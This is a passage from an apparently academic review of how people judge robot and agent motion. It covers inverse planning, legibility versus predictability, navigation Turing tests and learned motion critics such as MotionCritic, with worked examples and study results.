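To test the model, Baker and colleagues showed 16 adults animations of "aliens" moving through mazes with three marked goals, and asked at various points how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in the wall left a shortcut to goal B. When the alien went around the wall anyway, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. When the wall was solid, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same movement. People were comparing the alien's path with the other paths it could have taken, as they would need to do to judge its efficiency.

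Some aliens took paths that did not lead efficiently to any one goal. An observer can explain such a path as carelessness, a change of mind or a stop along the way. A model that allowed changes of mind correlated with people's ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model that allowed only carelessness. But a much simpler rule, that the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards, reached 0.96 and was enough for most of the mazes. It failed when the latest step was ambiguous and people relied on the earlier part of the path.

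A later experiment in the same series supported the planning account more clearly. Twenty-three people watched an alien travel to a goal several times, then predicted its route from a new starting point. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with a model that allowed stops along the way and −0.03 with the carelessness model. People were more likely to infer a deliberate stop when the detour was long and when the alien passed through the same place from different starting points.

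### The naive utility calculus

The grid model treats the agent's costs as known. In everyday life, observers have to infer these too, because a staircase that costs one person very little may be beyond another. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people assume agents choose the plan with the highest utility, where

utility = reward − cost,

and work back from the agent's choices to both quantities. The theory concerns what people assume about agents. It can be right about judges even if agents do not really choose this way.

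An observer cannot infer both the reward and the cost from a single choice, so they must know something about one to infer the other. In one experiment, five-year-olds learned that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked them equally. Both puppets took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When the researchers asked which puppet could not climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb. In another experiment, a puppet chose crackers when both snacks were equally close and cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said it preferred crackers, although it had chosen each snack once.

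### A detour on a grid

A small example shows how a detour can count for or against an agent. A robot has to reach a point four squares to its right, and nothing is in the way. Instead of going straight, it moves two squares up, four across and two down, passing a shelf. The direct route costs 4 and the detour costs 8. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the judge considers only these two routes, and that

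P(detour) = 1 / (1 + e^(β × (utility of direct route − utility of detour))).

The judge considers three explanations. The robot may be competent (β = 1) and want only to reach the end point. It may want the same thing but be error-prone (β = 0.25). Or it may be competent and have a reason to visit the shelf, worth 6 to it. In that case, the detour has a net cost of 8 − 6 = 2, so it is the better route. The starting beliefs in the table are invented.

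| Explanation | Belief beforehand | Chance of taking the detour | Belief after one detour | Belief after two detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, wants only the end point | 70% | 2% | 8% | Under 1% |
| Error-prone, wants only the end point | 20% | 27% | 35% | 16% |
| Competent, values something at the shelf | 10% | 88% | 57% | 84% |

A judge who sees one detour could conclude that the robot is less competent or that something on the shelf gave it a reason to detour. With these numbers, the shelf is the more likely explanation. If the judge can see that the shelf is empty, they can rule out this third explanation, and the chance that the robot is error-prone rises to 81%, even though the robot's movements are the same.

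The longer the detour, the more a competent robot must value the stop. This stop must be worth more than 4 to justify the extra steps, and if the detour added 10 steps, it would have to be worth more than 10. Liu and colleagues found that infants make this kind of inference. A second detour past the same shelf strengthens the case for a purpose, because an error-prone robot is unlikely to make the same long detour by mistake twice. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an early paper on inverse planning by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, reports that people reason in much this way. Sixteen people watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from different places, always through the same unmarked point. At first they expected it to run straight to the cheese from a new starting place, but with each run they grew more confident that it would pass through that point again.

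### What the judge thinks the agent knows

How people judge a detour also depends on what they think the agent believes. If a delivery robot takes a long corridor when a shorter one is clear, a visitor who can see both will think it is lost. But an engineer who knows that the robot's map marks the shorter corridor as closed will think the choice sensible. In Csibra and Gergely's account, the observer still assumes that the agent is rational, but judges its action against the world as the agent believes it to be.

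Children can do something similar by the age of four. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment where two puppets chose the same unfamiliar fruit and one of them then said "yuck". Children identified that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruit before. They attributed the bad result to ignorance rather than to a strange way of choosing. Someone who reasons like this can approve of a decision that turned out badly. Regret, as a measure of decisions, is based on the same separation of choice from outcome.

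Observers may also consider costs other than distance and effort. *Dangerous Ground* points out that these costs can include danger and missed opportunities. A robot that goes around a wet patch of floor seems to waste steps only to an observer who has not noticed the water.

This flexibility makes the efficiency view plausible but hard to test. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an infinite number of goals could explain any behaviour, since an observer can always suppose that the agent meant to make another stop. Their model avoids this by treating complicated goals as less likely from the start. Even so, researchers can use efficiency to predict a verdict only if they can find out separately what the judge thinks the agent wants, knows and finds costly. The instructions and marked goals settled most of this in the maze experiments, but someone comparing two short clips of a robot often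 has to guess.

### From expecting efficiency to approving of it

An infant who stares at a needless jump is surprised by it but may not object to it. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* suggests that infants can notice inefficiency without disapproving of it. Twenty-four infants aged 12 months looked longer at a character that took an unnecessary detour. This was strong evidence that infants notice inefficiency, since the data were about 324 times more likely if they do than if they do not. But another experiment in the paper did not support the idea that infants of this age understand helping as making another agent better off. The infants noticed when a character wasted its own effort, but did not show that they valued an act for saving someone else's. The maze studies with adults also don't show whether people approve of efficiency, because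 they asked what the alien wanted or where it would go next, not whether it had moved well.

Sometimes inefficiency even encourages people to copy an action. Csibra describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she had been holding a blanket around herself, only a minority did, and the others used their hands. The infants seem to have assumed that if she used her forehead when her hands would have been easier, she had a reason.

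Experiments with two-year-olds, reviewed by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, come closer to measuring approval. One puppet made a toy play music on the first attempt and another needed several. The toddlers preferred to play with the more competent puppet and judged it nicer. When both puppets refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers still preferred to play with the competent one, but they judged the other one nicer. Helping would have taken the less competent puppet more effort, so its refusal was easier to excuse.

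People can also approve of visible effort, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they dislike waste. The naive utility calculus can explain some of this, because effort is evidence of how much an agent cares. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people especially admire someone who commits to helping without knowing of any reward, and especially condemn someone who takes trouble to do harm. In both cases, the judge responds to what the effort reveals about the agent's aims. But a judge might instead value hard work for its own sake, which the calculus alone would not explain. An experiment could test between these explanations by telling judges exactly how much the agent cares and what it achieved, and varying only the effort. If they still preferred the agent that had worked harder, they could not be judging by efficiency.

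The results for robots are mixed. A cost that counts only time does not fit the cup experiments of Zhou and colleagues, in which the pausing arm took no longer but still seemed less competent. A cost that includes effort fits better, because an arm that pauses has to brake and start again. Combining time and effort could also explain why overall speed had no significant effect on perceived competence, since a faster arm takes less time but more effort. But a cost with two adjustable parts can fit many results, and the experiment did not measure how costly viewers thought the movement was.

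Waiting may also bother participants in an experiment less than it would bother someone at work. The people who accepted the slow handovers in the study by Calvert and colleagues had nothing else to do with the time, and someone receiving a hundred parts an hour might be less patient. People can also assume that a delay has a purpose, which may be why the game-playing arm seemed more intelligent when it paused before lifting a piece. Viewers could take that pause for thought about the next move, but they would have to think of another purpose if an arm paused while carrying a cup across a table.

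## The view that people approve of behaviour whose purpose is easy to read

On this view, an agent's behaviour looks right when judges can easily tell, early on, what it is for. The halting arm looks wrong because each stop makes them wonder whether it is still delivering the cup. This view often predicts the same judgements as the efficiency view, since an arm that goes straight to its target usually makes the target obvious. The predictions differ when possible targets lie close together. An arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups wastes no movement, but for much of the reach nobody can tell which cup it will take.

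### Predictability and legibility

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two qualities that roboticists had often treated as one. Predictability is how closely a trajectory matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the movement.

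Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, use handwriting to explain how predictable motion differs from motion whose purpose is easy to read. People write their diaries in their usual hand, with little effort, but take more care when someone else has to read their writing. Similarly, a robot arm that reaches directly for the object on the right is predictable. Swinging out to the right first is less predictable, but it shows sooner that the arm is not reaching for the object on the left.

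The most predictable path has the highest P(path | goal), while the most legible path has the highest P(goal | path). *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to show that one path has both properties when efficient motion towards the true goal would be very unlikely for a robot with any other goal. In a corridor, for example, a robot heading efficiently for one end cannot be heading for the other, so it doesn't need to exaggerate its motion.

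### The observer model

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and Srinivasa based theirs on the principle of rational action, much as inverse planning does. The observer expects the robot to keep some cost C low, and considers a trajectory exponentially less likely the more it costs:

P(trajectory) ∝ e^(−C).

Suppose the robot started at S and has now reached Q. To judge how likely this beginning would be if the goal were G, the observer compares two totals. One is the probability of all trajectories to G that begin in the observed way, and the other is the probability of all trajectories from S to G. Both totals cover infinitely many trajectories, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each by its cheapest member. (For quadratic costs, this changes the totals only by a constant factor.) If V_G(Q) is the cheapest possible cost of getting from Q to G, the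 result is

P(path so far | G) ∝ e^−(C(path so far) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)).

The exponent contains the cost of the path so far plus the lowest possible cost of going from there to G, minus the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the start. This difference is the extra cost of reaching G by way of the observed path instead of the best route. The lower the extra cost for a goal, the better that goal explains the movement. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, as in inverse planning.

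The cost of the robot's path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer compares goals. The observer's belief about the goal therefore depends on where the robot is now, not on how much effort it wasted getting there.

The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* during the movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

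A common weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The weight falls steadily to zero because every path that reaches the goal makes the goal obvious by the end.

### Reaching for one of two goals

Suppose cost is path length and a robot starts at (0, 0). Two equally likely goals, at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), are each 5 units away. The true goal is (3, 4).

If the robot moves one unit straight towards the true goal, it is then 4 units from that goal and 4.82 units from the other. The extra cost is 1 + 4 − 5 = 0 for the true goal and 1 + 4.82 − 5 = 0.82 for the other. The observer therefore gives the true goal a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.82) = 69%.

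If the robot instead moves one unit sideways to (1, 0), it is 4.47 units from the true goal and 5.66 units from the other. The extra costs are now 0.47 and 1.66, and the probability of the true goal rises to 77%. The total path is 5.47 units, about 9% longer than the direct one.

The next table shows both robots as they continue in a straight line to the goal. It uses a simple version of the legibility score, measured after each of the first four units.

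| Distance travelled | Weight | Direct path | Sideways first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 69% | 77% |
| 2 | 3 | 86% | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 96% | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| Weighted average | | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The sideways step helps only at the beginning. By the third unit the direct path is slightly clearer, but the early measurements count for more.

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the direct path and gradually changes it to raise the score. This produces exaggerated movements, similar to those animators use to make a character's intention clear, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate. The exaggeration increases when the goals are closer together. If there are three goals in a row, the direct path to the middle one is also the most legible, because a bend to either side would point to a neighbour. The planner may also take the robot closer to an obstacle than people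 would expect if this leads it away from the wrong goal.

### How well people match the model

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people. The videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. Some participants knew the goal. They drew the path they expected, watched a direct or an exaggerated reach, and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Others were not told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

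On average, people rated the direct reach 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the exaggerated one. People who had to guess the goal did better with the exaggerated reach, averaging 6.75 on a scale that rewarded fast correct answers, compared with 5.73 for the direct reach and 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences between the reaches were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation.

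The expectation ratings also depended on who was moving. For the dot, the direct reach clearly matched expectations better. Dragan and Srinivasa report the same for the human, but the paper prints a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint. For HERB, people did not find the direct reach more predictable.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another thought the robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the last thought it would push against the other object for support. The observer model depends on which movements observers think are efficient for the robot,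 and people who have never seen the robot have to guess.

Exaggeration helped less when the character was human. Its viewers were usually right when they answered, but they answered later than viewers of the other characters. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a small departure makes them less confident about the goal. If so, a robot that moves very much like a human may have less room to exaggerate.

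### When exaggeration goes too far

In the two-goal model, the further a robot swings out, the more certain the observer becomes of its goal, because wasted effort counts equally against both goals. Real observers have other explanations, such as a fault or a goal that nobody has mentioned. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, describe a method from earlier planning research that allows for this by adding random behaviour to the observer's list of explanations. An agent's behaviour counts as explicable if it keeps the probability of that added explanation low.

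A similar change to the worked example shows how much this can matter. Each goal has a score of e^(−extra cost), so a goal that the robot approaches with no extra cost scores 1. Suppose the observer also considers that the robot might be heading for neither goal, and gives this possibility a fixed score of 0.05. That number is invented, but any fixed score would have a similar effect.

| Distance moved sideways | Increase in total path length | True goal, if only two goals are possible | True goal, if "neither" is possible | Neither goal |
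|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 77% | 72% | 6% |
| 2 | 22% | 91% | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 40% | 96% | 71% | 26% |
| 4 | 62% | 98% | 46% | 53% |

More exaggeration in a robot's motion always helps if the observer considers only two explanations, that the robot is heading for one goal or the other. If the observer also considers that it may be heading for neither, exaggeration helps up to a point and then makes the observer doubt that the robot is heading for either goal.

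Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar pattern in people. They showed each participant one of seven versions of the dot's path, ranging from the direct one to very wide curves. They made the six curves by limiting the path's cost to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. There were 297 usable answers. The legibility score rose until the limit reached 40, then levelled off. The type of path accounted for about 20% of the variation, a much larger effect than in the first study.

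The researchers had expected the score to fall for the widest curves, but it did not fall significantly. Viewers of these curves mostly answered at the start or at the very end, so the score could have missed confusion in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. They were more often right, and more confident, with a cost limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. They were also much more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal when the limit was 320. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the planner exaggerate only within a "trust region", a maximum cost beyond which they do not rely on the observer model.

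### Observers who see only part of the movement

The original model assumes that the observer watches the whole movement and sees distances as they would appear on a map. But from across a table, two objects may appear in line, or the arm may hide one. Later planners project the path and the goals onto the observer's view and calculate legibility from that projection.

Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, also account for where the observer is looking. Their planner is meant for a robot that brings restaurant customers their orders. It predicts the path an observer would expect the robot to take to each possible customer, then favours movement that resembles the path to the right customer and differs from the others. It counts only the parts of the path within the observer's field of view, which they assume is 120 degrees wide, and adds a cost when the robot leaves that field.

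In a test of the legible planner, 132 people watched videos of a simulated robot in three parts and said which customer it was approaching. A score of 1 would mean that everyone was right every time, with the first part counting most. The estimated score was between 0.75 and 0.85 for the legible planner and between 0.5 and 0.6 for a standard one. The advantage came from the first half of the journey, and there was no significant difference in the third part, between 50% and 75% of the way.

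A path that is clear to one person can confuse another. Amirian and colleagues mention restaurant research in which paths designed for one customer's view helped that customer but could make the robot harder for others to read. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to plan for several observers at once, each with a limited view. The robot has to hide its goal from any hostile observers while showing it to the rest. It can stay out of a hostile observer's sight or move towards a decoy while that observer is watching. Because the same observer model can be used for honesty or deception, a robot that is easy to read is not necessarily trustworthy.

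Researchers have also tried to learn the cost from data instead of assuming it. In *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022), a neural network learns how strongly a position along the path suggests each goal. The training data can come from people who watch a trajectory and guess where the robot is going. This could help when nobody knows in advance what people expect of a robot, as with HERB. But the researchers trained and tested the network on scores from existing hand-written models, so their results show that it can imitate those models but don't show whether it can predict people's guesses.

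A robot may not always need to be as legible as possible. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adjust how clearly a robot's movement shows its goal. The team generated many curved paths to each goal and ranked them from −1 for the most ambiguous, through 0 for the most predictable, to 1 for the most legible. They then trained a diffusion model, a neural network that gradually turns random noise into a path, to produce a path with any requested rank. A second diffusion model turns the path into robot actions. In simulated reaching tasks, the robot always reached its goal, and at the highest setting it was about as legible as an earlier system built only for legibility. No people took part, so we don't know whether observers would notice the intermediate settings or which setting they would prefer.

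### Approval or faster understanding

Most of these experiments measured how soon people understood the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues also measured whether people liked what it did. In their 2015 experiment, 18 people prepared tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to collect the ingredients that matched the cup's colour. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: a predictable reach, a legible reach, and a "functional" reach that avoided collisions but could twist and turn. All three took the same time. The main test was an order for which the two possible cups stood close together.

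Participants worked out which cup the robot was reaching for 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. Twelve preferred the legible motion, when six would be expected if people chose among the three kinds of motion at random. But participants did not rate legible motion significantly higher than predictable motion for fluency, trust, or safety and comfort. They rated functional motion lower than both on every scale. People disliked motion that was hard to read, but once it was reasonably clear, making it clearer had only a small effect on how they rated the robot.

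The participants also misjudged what they had expected. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the direct reach, which some described as inefficient or thought had started towards the wrong cup. Ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91 across all three kinds of motion, though part of this must come from functional motion, which scored badly on both. Dragan and colleagues then showed videos of the legible motion and the direct reach to 16 other people who did not have to work with the robot. These people chose the direct reach as closer to what they expected about 70% of the time.

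This suggests that judges who have to coordinate with a robot may approve of whatever makes their own job easier, then explain their approval by calling the motion natural or direct. The researchers asked the 16 observers in the follow-up only about their expectations, so we don't know which motion they preferred. People who compare clips for preference learning are often in a similar position to these observers. If they already know what the agent is supposed to do, they don't need to infer its goal, so a movement that reveals the goal early is less useful to them.

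Legible behaviour also has to show the judge something they need to know. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor while a robot came the other way. The robot's planner chose movements that made either the robot's destination or its passing side as clear as possible. People moved more smoothly when the robot showed its passing side, particularly when it could change sides in response to them. They also rated it as more competent and found the encounter less mentally and physically demanding. A pedestrian can usually see which end of the corridor a robot is heading for, but needs to know whether to step left or right.

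In a second study, another 45 people met the robot, to test the effect of distraction. Legible motion still helped them walk smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect this. The observer model represents inattention by dividing the costs by a number λ, so that differences between goals count for less. In the two-goal example, setting λ to 2 reduces the observer's belief in the true goal from 77% to 64% after the sideways step, and from 69% to 60% after the direct one. Distraction therefore makes both movements less informative and reduces the difference between them. It does not explain why people would respond to the robot's motion without crediting it in their ratings. They may adjust their steps without thinking about why.

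Understanding an agent's purpose sooner is useful when the person can act on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot arm that helps a person who is steering it with a joystick. The robot guesses which object the person wants and moves towards it in a way that reveals the guess. The person can then let go if the guess is right, or correct it early if it is wrong. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, people understood the robot's guess better and spent less effort steering when its help was legible. Someone judging the same exaggerated movement from a video would not benefit in these ways, because they are not steering the arm.

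### What legible motion costs

The sideways step in the two-goal example made the path 9% longer, and a robot that makes thousands of reaches a day would travel the extra distance each time. In the tea experiment, all the movements took equally long, so participants never had to wait for the extra distance. Even then, legible motion did not make the whole task significantly faster. Some participants identified the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved.

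Legible motion can also look odd. Amirian and colleagues found that their planner sometimes produced a zig-zag path because it kept steering away from paths that would suggest the wrong customer. They leave open how to balance legibility against efficiency. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) weights legibility alongside four other costs: distance from the person, visibility, smoothness and departure from the robot's usual path. These can conflict, as when keeping a distance pushes the arm away from the person but staying visible pulls it closer. The researchers chose the weights by trial and error in simulation, so the weights do not measure how much people care about each quality.

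A movement can also have an obvious goal and still look wrong. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot may show clearly where it is going while it jitters, changes its plan abruptly or recovers from an error in an implausible way. In the cup experiments of Zhou and colleagues, the pausing arm looked wrong even though it took the same path to the same place as the arm that did not pause. In the two-goal model, a pause has no effect if cost is path length, because the robot stays where it is. Legibility in the strict sense, as information about the destination, therefore cannot easily explain why the pausing arm looks wrong. Viewers may have known where the cup was going and still wondered why the arm had stopped.

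## The view that people compare behaviour with learned examples

On this view, the halting arm looks wrong because its movement does not resemble the deliveries the judge remembers. Most people have seen others carry cups thousands of times, and a new delivery looks right if it resembles those. The judge needs no rule about jerk, effort or clarity of purpose. Smooth, direct movements look right because most of the remembered ones were smooth and direct.

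One way to write such a criterion is

cost = −log(how common behaviour like this is in the judge's experience).

If one movement is ten times as common as another, its cost is 2.3 lower, and the logistic rule predicts that the judge will choose it 10 times out of 11. The formula is short because a single term stands for everything the judge has seen. To write that term out, someone would have to describe how people sit, run, drink and hand things over, and how much each of these normally varies. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* argues that doing this by hand is not feasible. For instance, a rule about how feet should meet the ground does not penalise an arm that twists further than a real arm can.

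If this view is right, models trained on many examples should predict people's verdicts better than simple measures of movement do. People who have seen different behaviour should also disagree about what looks right.

### Equal skill, different verdicts

*Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell a trained agent from a human player when both ran to a target in a video game. The agents learned by trial and error from a reward that did not measure style. They gained points for approaching and reaching the target, and lost points for falling off the map and for each step they took. A "symbolic" agent received information such as the target's direction and distance as numbers. A "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

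Sixty employees of the researchers' company each watched ten pairs of videos. In six of the pairs, one video showed a human player. The employees picked out the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one.

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, repeated the test with online judges and added a third agent. The researchers had noticed that the first two agents swung the camera or turned suddenly, ran into walls, and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. The third agent was a copy of the hybrid one with a penalty for each of these faults. It could also turn by smaller angles, because it had 14 possible actions instead of 8. Each judge saw six pairs, each made up of one human player and one agent.

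| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid with penalties and finer turns | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

All three agents reached the target in about 60 steps, or roughly 12 seconds, so differences in skill do not explain the verdicts. An agent passed the test if the confidence interval for its judges' scores included 0.5, the score expected from guessing, and only the third agent passed. Its judges were probably guessing, since the middle half of them scored between 0.33 and 0.67, the spread six coin tosses would produce.

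Three penalties and some finer turns were enough to make an agent pass as human, which counts against the idea that the criterion is too rich to write down. But Milani and colleagues chose the penalties after seeing what looked wrong with the earlier agents, so they had used their own judgement to find the faults. A short clip of someone running to a target also gives judges few chances to notice anything else. The penalties removed the most obvious signs of a machine from one task, which is easier than describing how people move through a game.

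### What the judges said they looked for

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 written explanations by the reasons they contained. Judges most often mentioned how smoothly the character or camera moved, how the character responded to its surroundings, and whether it seemed to know where it was going. Smoothness made up about 40% of the reasons for calling a video human-like and 49% of the reasons for calling one less human-like. Other judges said only that a video felt natural, or that the character moved as they would have moved it.

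These reasons fit the views about human movement and efficiency as well as they fit this one, but the disagreements between judges are more revealing. Judges who were right more than 80% of the time tended to cite smooth movement as a sign of a human, while less accurate judges more often cited it as a sign of a machine. Milani and colleagues suggest that the less accurate judges expected an AI to navigate perfectly.

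Judges who are asked which video looks human may therefore be comparing it with two sets of examples, one of people and one of machines. Suppose two judges both think that half of human players move very smoothly, but one believes that 20% of agents do and the other believes that 90% do. If clips are equally likely to show a human or an agent, the first judge should be 50 / (50 + 20) = 71% confident that a very smooth clip shows a human, and the second only 50 / (50 + 90) = 36% confident. In this invented example, the same smoothness makes a clip look more human to one judge and less human to the other, so no single penalty on jerk could describe both judges.

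Judges also differed in which people they had in mind. They had to choose the video that "navigates more like a human would in the real world". In a sample of 53 explanations, only 2 were clearly about people in the real world and 11 were about people playing a game. The other 40 could have been about either. One judge ruled out a character because the jump it made would have injured a real person. Another thought bumping into a wall was a human thing to do, because players get distracted.

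Experience with video games did not detectably affect accuracy. This seems to be evidence against the view, since experienced players have seen far more examples of people playing. Milani and colleagues suggest that nearly everyone has seen enough walking and running to judge such a simple task, and that experience might matter more in a full game.

The earlier study provides some evidence that what people have just seen affects their verdicts. Devlin and colleagues also showed every judge four pairs of videos comparing a hybrid agent with a symbolic one. Half the judges saw the hybrid agent in all ten of their pairs and the symbolic agent in only four, and they chose the hybrid as more human-like 78% of the time. The other half saw the symbolic agent in all ten, and they chose the hybrid 62% of the time. Each agent did better with the judges who saw it more often. Devlin and colleagues mention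 exposure as a possible cause, along with anchoring, in which an early impression affects later judgements. They matched the two groups' videos on relevant characteristics, but did not design the study to separate these explanations.

### Programs that learn from examples of human play

Devlin and colleagues also trained programs to tell human play from agent play. The training data consisted of 100 recordings of human players and 198 of agents, with no judges' verdicts. The programs are a fairly direct test of the view because they could learn only what human play and agent play usually look like.

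The best programs agreed with the majority of judges on 85% of new pairs that contained a human and an agent. These programs received only the character's position over time. Programs that received the video did worse, probably because they learned irrelevant details of the training videos. However, the majority of judges had correctly identified the human in all of these pairs, so a program could agree with them by identifying the human correctly, whatever cues it used.

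The pairs with two agents removed this shortcut, and every program then did about as well as guessing or worse, with agreement between 23% and 53%. The judges still preferred the hybrid agent, but the programs could not predict this. Resemblance to examples of human play, at least as these programs measured it, did not explain why one agent looked more human than another.

### A critic trained on people's choices

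The largest test of a learned criterion trains the criterion on judges' choices. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* presents MotionPercept, a dataset of 52,563 preference pairs. Each question showed four computer-generated animations made from the same prompt, such as "walk" or "drink", without showing the prompt. Ten annotators, five men and five women, usually chose the best of the four. They could also answer that all were good or all were bad, but did so only 2.3% of the time. Each choice of a best animation gave three pairs, one for each animation it beat.

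All ten annotators agreed on 82% of the 312 questions they had in common. The guide they had studied probably helped. It told them to reject stuttering, impossible postures, body parts that passed through each other, and figures that drifted instead of walking. Annotators also had to pass a trial before they started. An expert then checked a tenth of each batch, and the annotators had to redo any batch that matched the expert's answers too rarely.

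The researchers then trained a reward model, MotionCritic, which scores an animation from the position of the body and the rotation of 24 joints over time. They compared it with simpler measures on 5,823 new pairs, and on a second test set made with a different animation program and labelled by a different annotator. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure used to predict the choice | Main test set | Second test set |
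|---|---|---|
| Foot sinks into the floor less | 54% | 56% |
| Lower acceleration | 64% | 67% |
| Lower jerk | 65% | 66% |
| More realistic contact with the ground | 72% | 70% |
| MotionCritic | 85% | 81% |

Low jerk predicts people's choices clearly better than guessing, but it misses about a third of them. How well each simple measure works also depends on the action. Low acceleration predicted 83% of choices between animations of sitting but only 53% between animations of jumping. This makes sense, because a seated person normally keeps fairly still and a jumping person cannot. For sitting, the ground-contact measure predicted 90% of choices, compared with 86% for MotionCritic. So people seem to penalise movement differently depending on the action, rather than applying one fixed penalty, as we would expect if they compare the figure with examples of the same action.

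A combination of simple measures could still predict choices better than any one of them. When the researchers combined acceleration, jerk and two measures of ground contact, they predicted 67% of choices in a smaller test. One of the ground-contact measures alone predicted 72% on the full set, so the method of combining them may have been poor. The result is therefore not good evidence that no formula can come close to the critic.

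MotionCritic seems to have learned more than the habits of its ten trained annotators. Five student volunteers who had not worked on the dataset compared real recordings of people, and their preferences followed the order of MotionCritic's scores. When the researchers tested the model only on annotators whose choices it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, so it had probably also learned some of the annotators' individual preferences.

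The critic made mistakes with another collection of recordings. Many of the movements it scored lowest were real but seemed to defy gravity, mostly because the recording left out an object the person was using. Someone who knew about the object would probably have found these movements normal.

### Training an animation program on the critic

The researchers also used MotionCritic to train the program that had generated many of the animations. They started with a finished version and trained it for 800 more steps to raise its animations' scores. The table shows the critic's average score, how often an action-recognition program identified the action in the prompt, and how far the animations as a group were from real recordings on a standard measure.

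| Training step | Critic's score | Action recognised | Distance from real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 98% | 0.13 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 98% | 0.11 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 98% | 0.18 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 92% | 0.54 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 88% | 0.50 |

For the first 600 steps, the score rose and the animations remained as recognisable as before. The score peaked at step 700, but recognition had already fallen to 92%, and by step 800 it was 88%. New volunteers who compared animations from different stages still preferred the later ones, which jittered, twisted and floated less.

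Neither the volunteers nor the original annotators saw the prompts, so the critic could not learn whether a figure's actions matched the prompt. An animation could score highly for beautiful movement even if the figure was doing something else. The fall in recognition may overstate this problem, because the recognition program can also fail on a correct but unusual performance. The researchers recommend against using the critic to evaluate animations from models it has helped to train.

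They also had to limit the reward for any single animation. Without a limit, training pushed a few animations to extremely high scores, which raised the average while the overall quality fell. They set the limit at 12, close to the highest score the critic gave to recordings of real people. Above the range of scores for real examples, a higher score no longer meant that a movement looked better.

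### Happy, sad and hesitant robots

Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, compared a short formula with a neural network more directly, by training both on the same kind of choices. They wanted a robot arm to carry, place and hand over objects in a happy, sad or hesitant style. The arm minimised

cost = style cost + λ × task cost,

where the task cost favoured short, smooth movements and λ set the balance between the two. A person looked at pairs of movements and picked the one that better expressed the style, making only 15 or 16 choices for each style.

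To design the formula, Zhou and Dragan recorded an actress doing everyday tasks in different moods. When she acted sad, she lowered her head and kept her arms close to her body. A robot arm has no head, so they used its hand instead and measured how far out it reached, how high it was, and how far it tilted from pointing straight up. The weights they learned were:

- happy cost = 0.03 × reach − 0.79 × height + 0.38 × tilt
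- sad cost = 0.97 × reach + 0.42 × height − 0.50 × tilt

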